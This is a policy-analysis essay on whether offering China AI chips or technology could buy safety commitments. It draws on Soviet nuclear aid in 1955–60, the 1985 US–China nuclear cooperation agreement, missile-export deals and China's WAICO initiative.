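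The test can include fear by adding a term, S, for the safety a country gains from the agreement itself. If S is greater than C, the country should sign without being offered any other benefits. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hotline has a C of 2 and an S of 5 for China. China gains 3 and needs no chips. For a halt with a C of 200, S would have to be above 200, more than forty times its value for the hotline. The objection is therefore a good one for commitments with a low C, where a benefits package may be wasted or may make a sensible precaution look like a concession to Washington.

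The evidence so far is against it for demanding commitments. Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt, and they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures. A serious accident could change that quickly. But S also depends on what the other side does. If China stopped and the United States continued, China would lose the benefits of continuing and still face most of the danger, so fear alone gives each country reason to hope the other will stop first.

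American and Soviet leaders feared nuclear war, and they signed arms control treaties without giving each other reactors. Fear made those treaties possible, but each government still insisted on limiting the other's weapons in exchange for limits on its own.

Fear of a dangerous technology may not be enough to make a country accept terms that look one-sided. The danger of atomic weapons was obvious after Hiroshima, but Moscow still rejected the 1946 American plan for international control because it saw the plan as a way to freeze the American lead. China is months behind in AI models and much further behind in chips, and it could see an American call to stop AI development in the same way.

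## What did the Soviet withdrawal of nuclear aid teach China?

China has received sensitive technology from a stronger power on a large scale before. Between 1955 and 1960, the Soviet Union helped it build a nuclear industry and, for part of that time, a nuclear weapon. Moscow then withheld a sample bomb it had promised, recalled its experts and left most of the projects unfinished. China tested its own bomb four years later. The episode is relevant to two terms of the test above, p (the chance that a supply lasts) and D (what China loses by depending on it).

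### What Moscow promised

When Nikita Khrushchev visited Beijing in October 1954, Mao Zedong told him that China was interested in nuclear weapons and hoped for Soviet help. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia 2012), a history drawn from Chinese and Russian archives, describes Khrushchev as taken by surprise. He advised Mao to spend the money on the economy and rely on Soviet nuclear protection, then offered a small research reactor. In Shen and Xia's account, he made even that offer because he was fighting for the Soviet leadership and needed Mao's backing.

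Mao wanted nuclear weapons as well as a reactor. In January 1955 the Chinese party leadership approved a weapons programme, two days before Moscow announced aid for peaceful atomic energy. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo that "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing" (quoted by the National Security Archive).

Khrushchev needed Mao more after June 1957, when rivals tried to remove him and China took his side. On 15 October the two governments signed an accord on new defence technology that went far beyond reactors.

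| What Moscow promised | What China received |
|---|---|
| A teaching model of an atomic bomb, with blueprints | Nothing |
| Equipment to enrich uranium for use in a bomb | Equipment for a plant at Lanzhou, but the Soviet installers left in July 1960 |
| Sample missiles, technical documents and help with production | R-2 missiles, anti-aircraft missiles and training |
| Help with a test site | Advice and design work until the experts left |

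Much of the aid the Soviets sent was outdated. They supplied the R-2, an improved version of the German V-2 rocket, which their own army had already retired. Moscow told its bomb specialists to lecture only on a 1951 design, and each could discuss only their own part of it. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge of China's advanced weapons, concluded that the Soviets meant to stay "a substantial distance ahead of us". American proposals to share only older AI models are likewise meant to preserve the American lead.

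Old technology was very useful to China in 1957. The rocket scientist Qian Xuesen told Chinese soldiers that the Soviet R-2 missile was not advanced but would save them detours. China had so little technology of its own that almost any help was an improvement, as it would be for the state with little AI in the earlier example.

### The letter of June 1959

Relations soured in the summer of 1958. Without consulting Moscow, China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and the Soviets then had to share the blame. During the fighting, an American Sidewinder missile landed in China without exploding. The Soviets asked for it. China stalled for months, then handed it over without the sensor that guided it to its target. Khrushchev decided to reconsider giving China the sample bomb.

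He did not say so at once. Soviet officials asked China to build a special storeroom for the model, then declared the finished storeroom insecure and approved it only after China added more security. According to a Russian oral history that Shen and Xia cite, the model was meanwhile under guard in sealed railway cars, and the order to send it never came.

Moscow explained its decision in a letter dated 20 June 1959, which an embassy official gave to Premier Zhou Enlai six days later. The *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959), translated in full in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, tied the decision to Soviet talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. Soviet leaders wrote that Western governments might wreck the talks if they learned that Moscow was giving China a bomb and its design. They added that China was at least two years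 from making the material for a bomb, and that Moscow could decide then what to do. Until then, Soviet experts would concentrate on helping China build its nuclear industry.

The test-ban talks were probably not the main reason Moscow withdrew its aid. Shen and Xia put more weight on the quarrels of 1958 and on Khrushchev's position at home, which was now so secure that he no longer needed Mao. But the stated reason was bad enough for Beijing, because its ally had set aside a signed promise so that it could reach an agreement with China's main enemy. That agreement was meant to stop China from testing nuclear weapons.

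Soviet aid also did not persuade China to hold back on nuclear weapons. According to the Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations*, China publicly backed Soviet disarmament proposals in return for nuclear help while it continued to develop its own bomb. In 1958, while the aid continued, Moscow asked China to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons, and China did not reply. When Moscow asked China in 1959 for its views on the spread of nuclear weapons, China answered that it expected the equipment for the "final products".

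Soviet nuclear aid may be the closest historical case to offering China benefits in exchange for restraint in a technology it was determined to have. The comparison is imperfect because Moscow had agreed to help China build the bomb and does not seem to have made restraint a condition. In return for a reactor, missiles and much of a uranium industry, Moscow got political support, which ended when China was asked for something that would limit its own programme.

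### The recall of the experts

The Soviet promise to keep helping China's nuclear industry lasted about a year. Soviet experts at China's Institute of Atomic Energy left in June 1960, and the last of the nuclear specialists had left by 23 August. They took important blueprints, although some left documents behind for their Chinese colleagues.

The Soviet Union recalled its experts in every field, so the usual figure of more than a thousand includes more than nuclear specialists. China put the number at 1,390. Khrushchev (1960), in *Letter, Khrushchev to the Central Committee of The Socialist Unity Party*, told the East German leadership there were about 1,500. The archive dates Moscow's formal notice of the recall to 18 July, while the People's Daily, as Taiwan Today quotes it, gave 16 July.

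Moscow blamed China for the withdrawal. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Note, the Soviet Embassy in Beijing to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1960), the embassy complained that Chinese officials had pressed anti-Soviet pamphlets on the experts, ignored their advice and even burned their recommendations. It also said that Moscow had offered to bring the experts home in 1956–57 and again in 1958, and that China had asked to keep them both times. Beijing asked Moscow to reconsider in 1960 as well, because it wanted the help to continue despite its talk of standing alone.

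The withdrawal did serious damage. The Soviet Union had agreed to help with 30 nuclear industrial projects, and Shen and Xia report that only nine were complete by September 1960. Another nine shut down for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers often had to start over because they had not yet mastered the key technology.

China stated the lesson most directly in a letter to Moscow of 29 February 1964. The Communist Party of China (1964) accused the Soviets of tearing up 343 contracts and scrapping 257 joint projects within a month, during a run of natural disasters, and of using their experts as "an instrument for exerting political pressure". It also accused them of seeking an agreement with the United States "on the monopoly of nuclear weapons". The party refused Khrushchev's recent offer to send experts again, writing, "To be frank, the Chinese people cannot trust you."

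China gave up less by that refusal in 1964 than it would have in 1960, because it was less than eight months from testing a bomb. The letter was also less absolute than its best-known line suggests. The party proposed to import 220 million roubles' worth of Soviet goods that year, and it was willing to exchange experts on equal terms if any country that unilaterally cancelled an agreement paid for the resulting losses. AI benefit-sharing proposals rarely include such compensation, which would not make supply more reliable but would make the giver pay for breaking a promise.

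### How much had the aid contributed?

China called its first bomb project 596, after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959. In July 1959 Zhou passed on the leadership's decision to "start from the very beginning" and aim to master the technology in five years and stockpile bombs in eight. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, a few months after the five-year mark.

China already had a foundation to build on when Soviet aid ended. Zhou had admitted in January 1955 that it had "no foundation in this area", but by 1960 it had a working reactor, uranium mines, partly built factories and thousands of trained people. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six nuclear agreements it signed with Moscow. The Publishers Weekly review of *China Builds the Bomb*, a history by John Lewis and Xue Litai, similarly describes Soviet help as critical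 at the start, but credits the Chinese with doing most of the work without it.

*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* disputes Soviet claims to have saved China at least 15 years and treats the aid as a long-run hindrance. Moscow certainly exaggerated its help. Khrushchev told a Japanese delegation in October 1964 that the Soviets had kept no secrets from China, but they had withheld important parts of uranium enrichment technology, and China's first bomb used enriched uranium. Still, it is hard to see how a country with almost no nuclear physicists would have moved faster without Soviet reactors and teachers.

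The Soviet letter also allows a rough estimate of the delay. If in June 1959 China was at least two years from making bomb material, it could not have tested a bomb before mid-1961 even with full Soviet help. The withdrawal therefore delayed China's first test by at most a little over three years.

Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy, later called the decision to withhold the bomb from China a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese programme and left the Soviet Union without leverage. China had already received most of what it needed in a form that Moscow could not take back.

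This complicates the test in the previous section, which assumes that a recipient gains nothing if the supply stops. Engineers trained on foreign equipment still know how it works after the deal ends, and delivered chips keep running until they wear out. Online access to a model leaves much less behind. A near-peer that expects a deal to collapse should therefore prefer training and hardware to online access.

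### Self-reliance from Mao to Xi

Self-reliance was Communist Party doctrine before any Soviet expert left China. Mao called it *zili gengsheng*, roughly "regeneration through one's own efforts", a phrase that dates from the years when the party governed poor, blockaded areas during the war with Japan. In a January 1945 speech, he said that the party hoped for foreign aid but could not depend on it. Ten years later, he told colleagues that China would succeed with Soviet nuclear help and could also succeed alone.

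The doctrine therefore allowed foreign aid as long as China could do without it. The events of 1959 and 1960 moved China further toward self-reliance. That November, Nie recommended that China "rely primarily on our own efforts" for new materials and treat foreign aid as secondary.

Xi Jinping has again made self-reliance central to technology policy, usually with a newer phrase, *zili ziqiang*, officially translated as "self-reliance and strength". The revival accelerated in spring 2018, when Washington banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which soon had to halt its main operations. New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) describes how Xi toured high-tech facilities that spring, called for self-reliance and praised China's Cold War achievements.

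Later speeches base the case for self-reliance on present-day competition. *Strive for Greater Strength and Self-Reliance in Science and Technology* (Xi, 2023), the official text of a May 2021 speech, called innovation "one of the main fields of international strategic competition" and pointed to rising protectionism and changing supply chains. In October 2022, Xi told the party to "resolutely win the battle of key and core technologies". Axios' *Xi pushes to accelerate China's scientific "self-reliance"* (2022) connected this line to the AI chips Washington had just restricted. Xi (2024) repeated the goal of making China a science and technology power by 2035. In a 2026 speech reported by the Botswana Daily News, he called the 2026–2030 five-year plan a critical phase in reaching that goal.

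Xi's praise for the weapons scientists' era is the documented link to the Soviet withdrawal, which he does not mention in any of these passages. The explicit comparisons come from commentators. In the South China Morning Post's *Back to the future of self-reliance for China's military technology*, the Beijing military expert Li Jie complains that today's scientists have lost the spirit of the generation that built "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the Chinese name for the nuclear, missile and space programmes, and urges them to learn from it.

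The idea that the Soviet withdrawal in 1960 drives China's chip policy is an inference, though a reasonable one, since the bomb programme is a celebrated success and an example of what to do when a foreign supplier leaves. But even without the Soviet precedent, the US sanctions on ZTE and the 2022 chip controls are enough to explain why Beijing would distrust an American supply and set p low.

### China kept buying foreign technology

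Despite the Soviet withdrawal, China later bought foreign technology on a large scale. In 1973, while Mao was still in power, it began a programme to buy about $4.3 billion of industrial plants, mainly from Japan and the West. After 1978, Deng Xiaoping based growth partly on imports and foreign investment. China bought a steelworks from Japan and made cars with Volkswagen. From 2004 it bought high-speed trains from Japanese and European companies, along with much of the technology to build them, and Chinese manufacturers later made their own.

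Xi has not rejected Deng's approach. DigiChina's *Experts* (2020) describes a speech he gave to scientists in September 2020 as both echoing and updating Deng. Nine foreign experts received awards at the 2026 meeting where Xi again called for self-reliance, according to Tracking People's Daily's *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*. Chinese AI companies have also kept seeking Nvidia chips despite export controls.

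Even the bomb programme drew on countries other than the Soviet Union. Qian Xuesen had trained in the United States. Qian Sanqiang, sometimes called the father of the Chinese bomb, had spent more than a decade in France, where he studied under Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. According to the Nuclear Museum, Irène Joliot-Curie also gave a Chinese chemist radium for nuclear research in 1951.

China has many times accepted technology that a foreign government could cut off, when the technology was useful and its engineers could learn from it, so the events of 1960 did not teach it to refuse all such imports. But in return it mostly gave money and access to its market, and the sellers did not ask it to hold back its own industry (American reactors, which came with nonproliferation pledges, are a partial exception). If deliveries stop, a buyer can stop paying, but a country that had halted a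 large training programme in exchange for chips could not get the lost months back.

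## Did the 1985 US–China nuclear agreement show that access can buy commitments?

The sale of American reactors to China is the closest precedent for offering it AI benefits in return for promises. In July 1985 the United States agreed to open civilian nuclear trade with China, which had already had nuclear weapons for two decades. American officials hoped that China would in turn stop helping other countries acquire them. Congress set conditions, and American companies could not export under the agreement until March 1998. By then China had made many of the nonproliferation commitments that the United States wanted.

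The prospect of buying American reactors probably helped persuade China to make the last of those commitments, most importantly a written promise to end nuclear cooperation with Iran. It explains much less of what China did before 1996. The bargain also covered only China's nuclear dealings with other countries, not its own weapons programme.

### An agreement without inspections

Two disputes slowed the talks, which began in 1981, according to *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (Kan and Holt, 2007), a Congressional Research Service report. American law required China to get US approval before enriching or reprocessing American nuclear material, because both processes can yield material for bombs. China saw this as an infringement of its sovereignty. The United States also wanted IAEA safeguards on whatever it supplied, but the head of the US arms control agency told President Reagan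 that the Chinese "adamantly refused".

The agreement's final text was loose on both safeguards and reprocessing. It replaced safeguards with visits and exchanges of information, on terms that the two governments would settle later. The acting chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote to Reagan that a clear statement of American consent rights over reprocessing would have been better.

China made its promises about its exports outside the agreement. Premier Zhao Ziyang said in January 1984 that China did not help other countries develop nuclear weapons, and Vice Premier Li Peng added a year later that it would not do so. The American negotiator, Richard Kennedy, reportedly wrote down an understanding of what these statements meant. Edward Markey, the congressman who led the opposition to the agreement, told a House committee that Chinese officials had nodded at this document but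 declined to sign it.

Another congressman, Stephen Solarz, made the best case for going ahead. He argued that the United States would lose little by trying, because even if China broke its word and used American technology to help another country build a bomb, it could have given the same help without the agreement. Markey answered that an exception for China would leave Washington without an objective standard to apply to Pakistan, India or Libya.

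### What Congress asked for

Congress approved the agreement in December 1985, but it barred exports until the president certified three things:

- The visits and exchanges of information would be effective in ensuring peaceful use.
- China had supplied more information about its nonproliferation policy, and was not violating the American law that bars nuclear exports to countries that help others get the bomb.
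- The United States remained free to refuse Chinese requests to reprocess American fuel, although it had promised to consider them favourably.

Neither Reagan nor George H. W. Bush made the certification. President Clinton later told Congress that the reason was continuing questions about contacts between Chinese organisations and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme.

After the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989, Congress set further conditions for nuclear trade with China. A law of February 1990 suspended nuclear cooperation until the president certified that China had given "clear and unequivocal assurances" that it was not helping any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them. The president also had to report either that China had made progress on political reform or that ending the suspension was in the American national interest. The national-interest option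 let a president restore the trade without any political reform in China.

### What China did in the meantime

Most of the dates below come from Kan and Holt, and the rest from the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

| Date | What China did | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | Joined the IAEA | Talks on the nuclear agreement were under way |
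| March 1992 | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty | American nuclear cooperation was under suspension |
| May 1996 | Pledged not to assist nuclear facilities without safeguards, in Pakistan or elsewhere | Washington was considering sanctions over a sale to Pakistan |
| July to September 1996 | Stopped nuclear tests and signed the test-ban treaty | Many governments were pressing it to do so |
| May to September 1997 | Issued a directive on nuclear exports, then binding regulations with a control list | Talks on activating the agreement were in their third year |
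| 16 October 1997 | Joined the Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear suppliers | President Jiang Zemin was about to visit Washington |
| October 1997 | Promised in writing not to start new nuclear projects in Iran | The two sides completed the exchange on the day of the summit |
| June 1998 | Issued rules for exports with both civilian and nuclear uses | Clinton was about to visit Beijing |

China made its May 1996 pledge after a subsidiary of its state nuclear company sold 5,000 ring magnets to the Pakistani laboratory that enriched uranium for the country's bomb. The magnets are parts for gas centrifuges, which do the enriching. Washington held up Export-Import Bank loans for business in China while the two governments argued, and Chinese leaders insisted they had not known about the sale. On 10 May the State Department announced that it would not impose sanctions, citing a new promise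 that China made public the next day.

The promise on Iran was harder to get. China's nuclear cooperation with Iran was officially peaceful and under IAEA safeguards, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed it. China nevertheless suspended the sale of two power reactors and cancelled a uranium conversion plant. It also named Iran in a written promise, though it was reluctant to name any third country in writing. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1997), officials said that the text was confidential for that reason and that members of Congress could read it. Within days, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman told reporters that "the question of assurance does not exist", according to the Wisconsin Project's *China*, a list of Chinese nonproliferation promises. Beijing was apparently willing to make the concession as long as it did not have to acknowledge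 it publicly.

China refused outright one American request, which was to supply nuclear technology only to countries that accept safeguards on all their nuclear facilities. China had civilian projects in Pakistan and India, neither of which accepted such safeguards, and it was not prepared to suspend the projects. The Americans went ahead without this commitment because neither the treaty nor Congress's conditions required it, but they said they would keep pressing China to make it.

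Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998. In *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, Clinton (1998) cited the 1996 pledge and the two sets of export rules from 1997, and reported that ending the suspension was in the national interest. Sixty-two members of Congress had urged him not to certify, but Congress did not block the agreement before the review period ended on 18 March.

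### The reactor trade

China had now met the conditions, but it had gained only the right to apply for a separate licence for each export. Over the next two years, the US Department of Energy held up 16 applications to export nuclear technology because the United States wanted one blanket assurance that China would not pass the technology on, while China offered assurances case by case. The two governments settled the procedure in September 2003.

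Westinghouse, then British-owned, bid for four reactors in February 2005, competing against French and Russian companies. It signed a contract worth an estimated $8 billion in July 2007, 22 years after the two governments signed their agreement. Chinese and foreign sources cited by Kan and Holt say Westinghouse won because of its terms for technology transfer. China wanted to learn how to build the reactor, the AP1000, and Westinghouse agreed to teach it.

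By 2015 the first four reactors were under construction, and Chinese companies were due to take over a growing share of the work on 32 more. In its 2015 update of *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, the Congressional Research Service reported that China had developed a larger version of the design and planned to export it. Westinghouse acknowledged that the American share of the work would shrink. In the terms of the earlier test, the benefit raised A, the value of what China could get without the United States, which made any later offer of reactors worth less.

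In 2015, the two governments replaced the expiring agreement with a new one meant to last 30 years. American export applications were put on hold in 2017, when the White House began a policy review, according to *DOE Announces Restrictions on Commercial Nuclear Trade with China* from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association. New rules followed in October 2018. As set out in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. Policy Framework on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with China* (2018), they still favoured equipment sales for the AP1000 projects, but for small and advanced reactors they favoured only sales that transferred no more know-how than the customer needed to install and run the equipment. TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, had agreed in 2015 to build its first reactor in China, but the restrictions ended that plan, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

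Ford (2019), in *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China*, set out the reasoning as the State Department official in charge of nonproliferation. Ford listed five problems with the Chinese nuclear industry:

- Beijing uses it as a tool of national power.
- It puts strategic aims ahead of commercial ones.
- It neglects safety.
- It steals foreign technology.
- It works with the Chinese military, especially on reactors for submarines and ships.

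Two American indictments supported the charge of theft, one in 2014 of Chinese military hackers for breaking into Westinghouse and one in 2016 of a Chinese state nuclear company for conspiring to steal nuclear technology. But none of the five problems was a breach of the promises on Pakistan and Iran that had opened the trade. From China's point of view, the United States took 13 years to deliver the benefit and cut it back 20 years later, largely over matters outside the original bargain. A Chinese official using this record would not estimate p, the chance that an American supply lasts, to be high.

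### Did access produce the pledges?

The Clinton administration said it did. Einhorn, in *2/4 Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*, told a House committee in February 1998 that China had sought to activate the agreement to get American equipment and technology. He said the administration had therefore used Congress's conditions as "tools" in two and a half years of talks. A White House official who briefed reporters on the summit thought the Chinese had recognised that they "could either have nuclear cooperation with us or with Iran".

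Robert Einhorn was the State Department's deputy head of nonproliferation and had a deal to defend, so his testimony should be discounted somewhat. But *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001), an independent review of twenty years of US–China arms control, also says the agreement was activated in exchange for many of China's then-recent policy changes. China made its first nonproliferation promises in the early 1980s while it was negotiating the agreement, and it issued its export rules in the months before certification.

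The years between those two periods don't fit this explanation. Einhorn conceded that China had helped Pakistan's nuclear programme even after signing the agreement in 1985, and Clinton's report to Congress dated Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran to June 1985, a month before the signing. Neither the promise of access nor a decade of withholding it ended this help. If the prospect of American reactors were enough to change China's conduct, it should have done so well before 1996.

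Motives other than access fit several of the pledges better. China joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty while the United States had nuclear cooperation suspended, and membership was not among Congress's conditions. Medeiros traces the decision to the late 1980s, when the United States and the Soviet Union had begun to cut their arsenals, which weakened China's old objection that the superpowers should disarm first. Developing countries had also become more supportive of the treaty, and China did not want to stand apart from them. Its isolation after Tiananmen influenced only the timing. Beijing announced the decision in August 1991 during a visit by Japan's prime minister, the first by the leader of a major industrial democracy since the crackdown.

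The test ban is the most interesting case for AI because it was the only one of these steps that held back China's own weapons programme. China was modernising its nuclear forces and had carried out far fewer tests than any other nuclear power in the talks. It joined the talks reluctantly and, according to Medeiros, gave way under strong international pressure, including protests from Central Asian states and a suspension of Japanese loans. Medeiros's account does not mention American reactors. The treaty's terms were also the same for the other nuclear powers.

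The simplest explanation for China's May 1996 pledge on Pakistan is sanctions. The pledge came after about three months without Export-Import Bank loans, by Einhorn's count, and it ended the threat of further penalties. But sanctions and benefits are hard to separate here, because the loans were a benefit China was used to and Washington withheld them until it got a promise.

The case that access bought a commitment is strongest for the remaining one, the written assurance on Iran. The United States had made it an explicit condition, China gave it at the last moment, and no treaty required it. But Jiang's visit also gave Beijing a reason to settle. It was the first state visit to the United States by a Chinese leader since Tiananmen, and Medeiros writes that many senior leaders in Beijing saw it as the "real normalization" of relations. At the same summit, China promised to stop selling two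 types of anti-ship cruise missile to Iran. The nuclear certification did not depend on that promise, so China made it for some reason other than reactors, and the wish for a successful visit can explain it.

The Americans also wanted a success. Three weeks earlier, one speaker at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing had objected that the desire for a good summit should not drive such a big decision.

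China may also have concluded that helping Iran was a bad idea. *China and Non-Proliferation* (The National Interest, 2003), by an American participant in the talks, recounts a private conversation some years later in which a senior Chinese official said that Chinese intelligence had weighed the information Washington shared and agreed that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons. The remark isn't conclusive, because a government looks better saying it changed its mind than admitting it abandoned a customer in exchange for reactors. But one of the officials at the 1997 White House briefing gave the same explanation first, while warning that it was speculation. If that explanation is right, C, what China gave up by making the commitment, was small, and a modest benefit would have been enough to outweigh it.

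Concern for its reputation pushed China in the same direction. According to The National Interest, Chinese leaders wanted to be seen as responsible and law-abiding, and reacted strongly even to sanctions that had almost no material effect. This would help explain why China accepted rules that other suppliers already followed, such as the international control lists.

Einhorn told Congress that China had already arranged to buy reactors from France, Russia and Canada, and that these suppliers would not demand as much on nonproliferation. American technology was attractive, but it added only a limited amount to these alternatives, so it is unlikely that China wanted reactors alone. China more likely saw activating the agreement as part of a larger package: better technology, the end of a sanction that dated from Tiananmen, and a successful state visit. American diplomacy also clearly mattered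 to the outcome. The Rising Powers Initiative's *Reluctant Restraint*, a summary of Medeiros's later book, credits it with a "significant and enduring role" in China's gradual recognition that proliferation was dangerous. Persuading China of that danger is different from buying a commitment, and the effects can last longer than the trade.

### Did China keep its word?

The agreement mostly showed that access can secure commitments on Iran. The Congressional Research Service's review of the agreement found no Chinese nuclear cooperation with Iran in the public US intelligence reports for 1997 to 2011. But its separate report on proliferation cites an intelligence report of "some interactions of concern" in 2003, a company in Dalian that supplied graphite and special steel in 2007, and another company that supplied valves and gauges for enrichment in 2010. The large state projects stopped,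 but smaller sales by Chinese companies continued. In 2015, the American official responsible for nonproliferation told the Senate that China still lacked the enforcement capacity and some of the laws it needed to control such exports.

In Pakistan, China followed the wording of its promises more closely than their purpose. It continued to build power reactors there under IAEA safeguards, which the 1996 pledge allowed. In May 2004, just before joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it signed a contract for a second Pakistani reactor. The group bars nuclear sales to countries that keep some of their nuclear facilities outside safeguards, but this reactor was exempt because the contract came first. China later agreed to build several more reactors, which the Obama administration called inconsistent with China's commitments to the group.

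### Satellite launches and missiles

The United States tried a similar exchange to limit China's missile exports. American companies wanted to launch satellites on Chinese rockets, which brought business to China's space industry, but they needed export licences to send the satellites there. According to Medeiros, China agreed in the late 1980s to stop exporting intermediate-range missiles, which it had recently sold to Saudi Arabia, in exchange for American offers to allow the launches.

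Sanctions played a larger part in the next promise. The United States imposed them on China in 1993 over sales to Pakistan of the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. In October 1994 China pledged not to sell complete missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, and the United States lifted the sanctions. The National Interest article reported no known sales of complete missiles of that class afterwards, though transfers of parts and technology continued.

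For a time China was slow to fill even Pakistan's existing orders. Then India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, an American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade a year later, and China objected to US arms sales to Taiwan. Chinese missile exports picked up again. The United States threatened new sanctions and stopped licensing satellites for launch in China.

In November 2000, after most of a year of talks, China promised to publish export controls for missile technology and not to help any country develop ballistic missiles capable of carrying nuclear weapons. In return, the United States agreed to waive sanctions for past sales and to resume the satellite licences.

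The 2000 deal lasted less than a year. A Chinese company reportedly sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components in the first months of 2001, and on 1 September the United States imposed new sanctions that again denied China the satellites. China did publish the missile controls in August 2002, almost a year after the United States had withdrawn its side of the deal and two months before Jiang visited President George W. Bush in Texas. The timing suggests that the coming summit did more than the satellite licences to get the controls published, although the 2000 deal had defined what China was to publish.

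This result counts against Einhorn's argument that the power to revoke licences would keep China to its promises. Washington could revoke satellite licences as easily as nuclear ones, and had just shown that it would, yet the shipments to Pakistan continued. The nuclear and missile deals differed mainly in what China had to give up. Iran was a customer whose nuclear ambitions had begun to worry Beijing, while Pakistan was an old strategic partner facing an India that had just tested nuclear weapons. China also used its missile exports to press Washington over missile defences for Taiwan, so ending them entirely would have meant losing leverage on the issue it cared about most.

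The failure may have happened partly because the Chinese government lacked control over Chinese companies. US intelligence later described the suppliers of Pakistan's missile programme as mainly private, though the Congressional Research Service cautions that such firms can have official backing. Companies can break a promise their government has signed, and export rules do little without people to enforce them.

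### How AI differs

A power reactor stays where it is built, does one job, and needs fuel and parts that the seller can license one by one. Advanced chips are easy to move, and the same chip can train a medical model or a military one. Kan and Holt expected the Westinghouse sale to have no direct effect on China's nuclear weapons, because that type of reactor is poorly suited to making bomb material and China already had military reactors for that. Yet American officials came to fear that even the reactors would help the Chinese navy, particularly through the AP1000's unusual sealed pumps. If that fear could close off much of the reactor trade, a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, would raise it from the start.

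The American request was also clear. The IAEA had been defining and inspecting safeguards for decades, so negotiators could ask China to stop helping facilities that lacked them. They could also ask for export controls, since other suppliers had already written lists that China could copy. When members of Congress wanted to add conditions on missiles and chemical weapons, Einhorn refused to keep "moving the goalposts", arguing that China would have no reason to make hard choices if the terms kept changing. AI has no comparable lists, and governments have not agreed on what a dangerous model is or how to check for one, so China could do much of what an American negotiator asked without knowing whether it had done enough to receive the promised benefits.

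Most of China's promises concerned other countries' weapons. The closest AI equivalent would be a promise not to supply dangerous systems to third parties, which would not restrict China's own frontier research. Even this might be harder for China to make than the promise on Iran was, because Chinese developers publish many of their best models for anyone to download. Inspections of China's data centres or a cap on its training runs would be much closer to the demand for safeguards on American-supplied reactors, which China refused in 1985 and never had to accept under that agreement.

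Finally, China had a weaker domestic alternative in nuclear power than it now has in AI models. Nuclear power supplied about 1 percent of its electricity in 1999, and before the Westinghouse deal few experts thought China had a reactor that could compete on the world market. Its AI models are months behind the leader's. Its position in chips is more like its earlier position in reactors, and it has fewer foreign chip suppliers to turn to than it had reactor suppliers in 1998. But the most valuable part of the Westinghouse offer was the knowledge of how to build the reactors. The equivalent in AI would be the technology for making advanced chips, which Washington has more reason to withhold than the chips themselves.

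## Does China see itself as a receiver or a provider of AI benefits?

China bought nuclear reactors and wanted to learn how to build them, but in AI its leaders present it mainly as a provider. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, delivered at the opening of Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi (2026) called China a "responsible major country" committed to providing "international public goods relating to AI". Everything he promised would go from China to developing countries. In *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a DigiChina forum of China specialists, Arcesati ranks the speech among Xi's most significant public statements on AI.

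An American offer that treats China as needing AI would put it in the role that Xi has given to poorer countries. China still wants foreign technology, especially chips, so in practice it is also a receiver. But it asks for chips as a customer shut out of the market, and would probably find them harder to accept as aid.

### From the 2023 initiative to a Shanghai organisation

China set out its position in October 2023 in the Global AI Governance Initiative, a foreign ministry statement of principles. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements, quotes the initiative's support for talks at the United Nations on "an international institution to govern AI". SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights the initiative's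 principles that countries should respect each other's sovereignty when they deploy AI, and that they should develop AI as a global public good so that poorer countries do not fall further behind.

In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, which means training, infrastructure and technology that help other countries use and govern AI. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a Fudan University report (Yao, 2026), counts 143 states that co-sponsored or supported it. Such resolutions are not binding, so this support shows that the subject is popular but does not oblige any state to pay for anything. That September China published its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, which, according to the state-owned Global Times (2025), covers infrastructure, industry, training, data management and security.

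Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. A plan released there (full text in Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) again called AI an international public good.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement. They included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations at the conference, probably meaning the 28 other signatories. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

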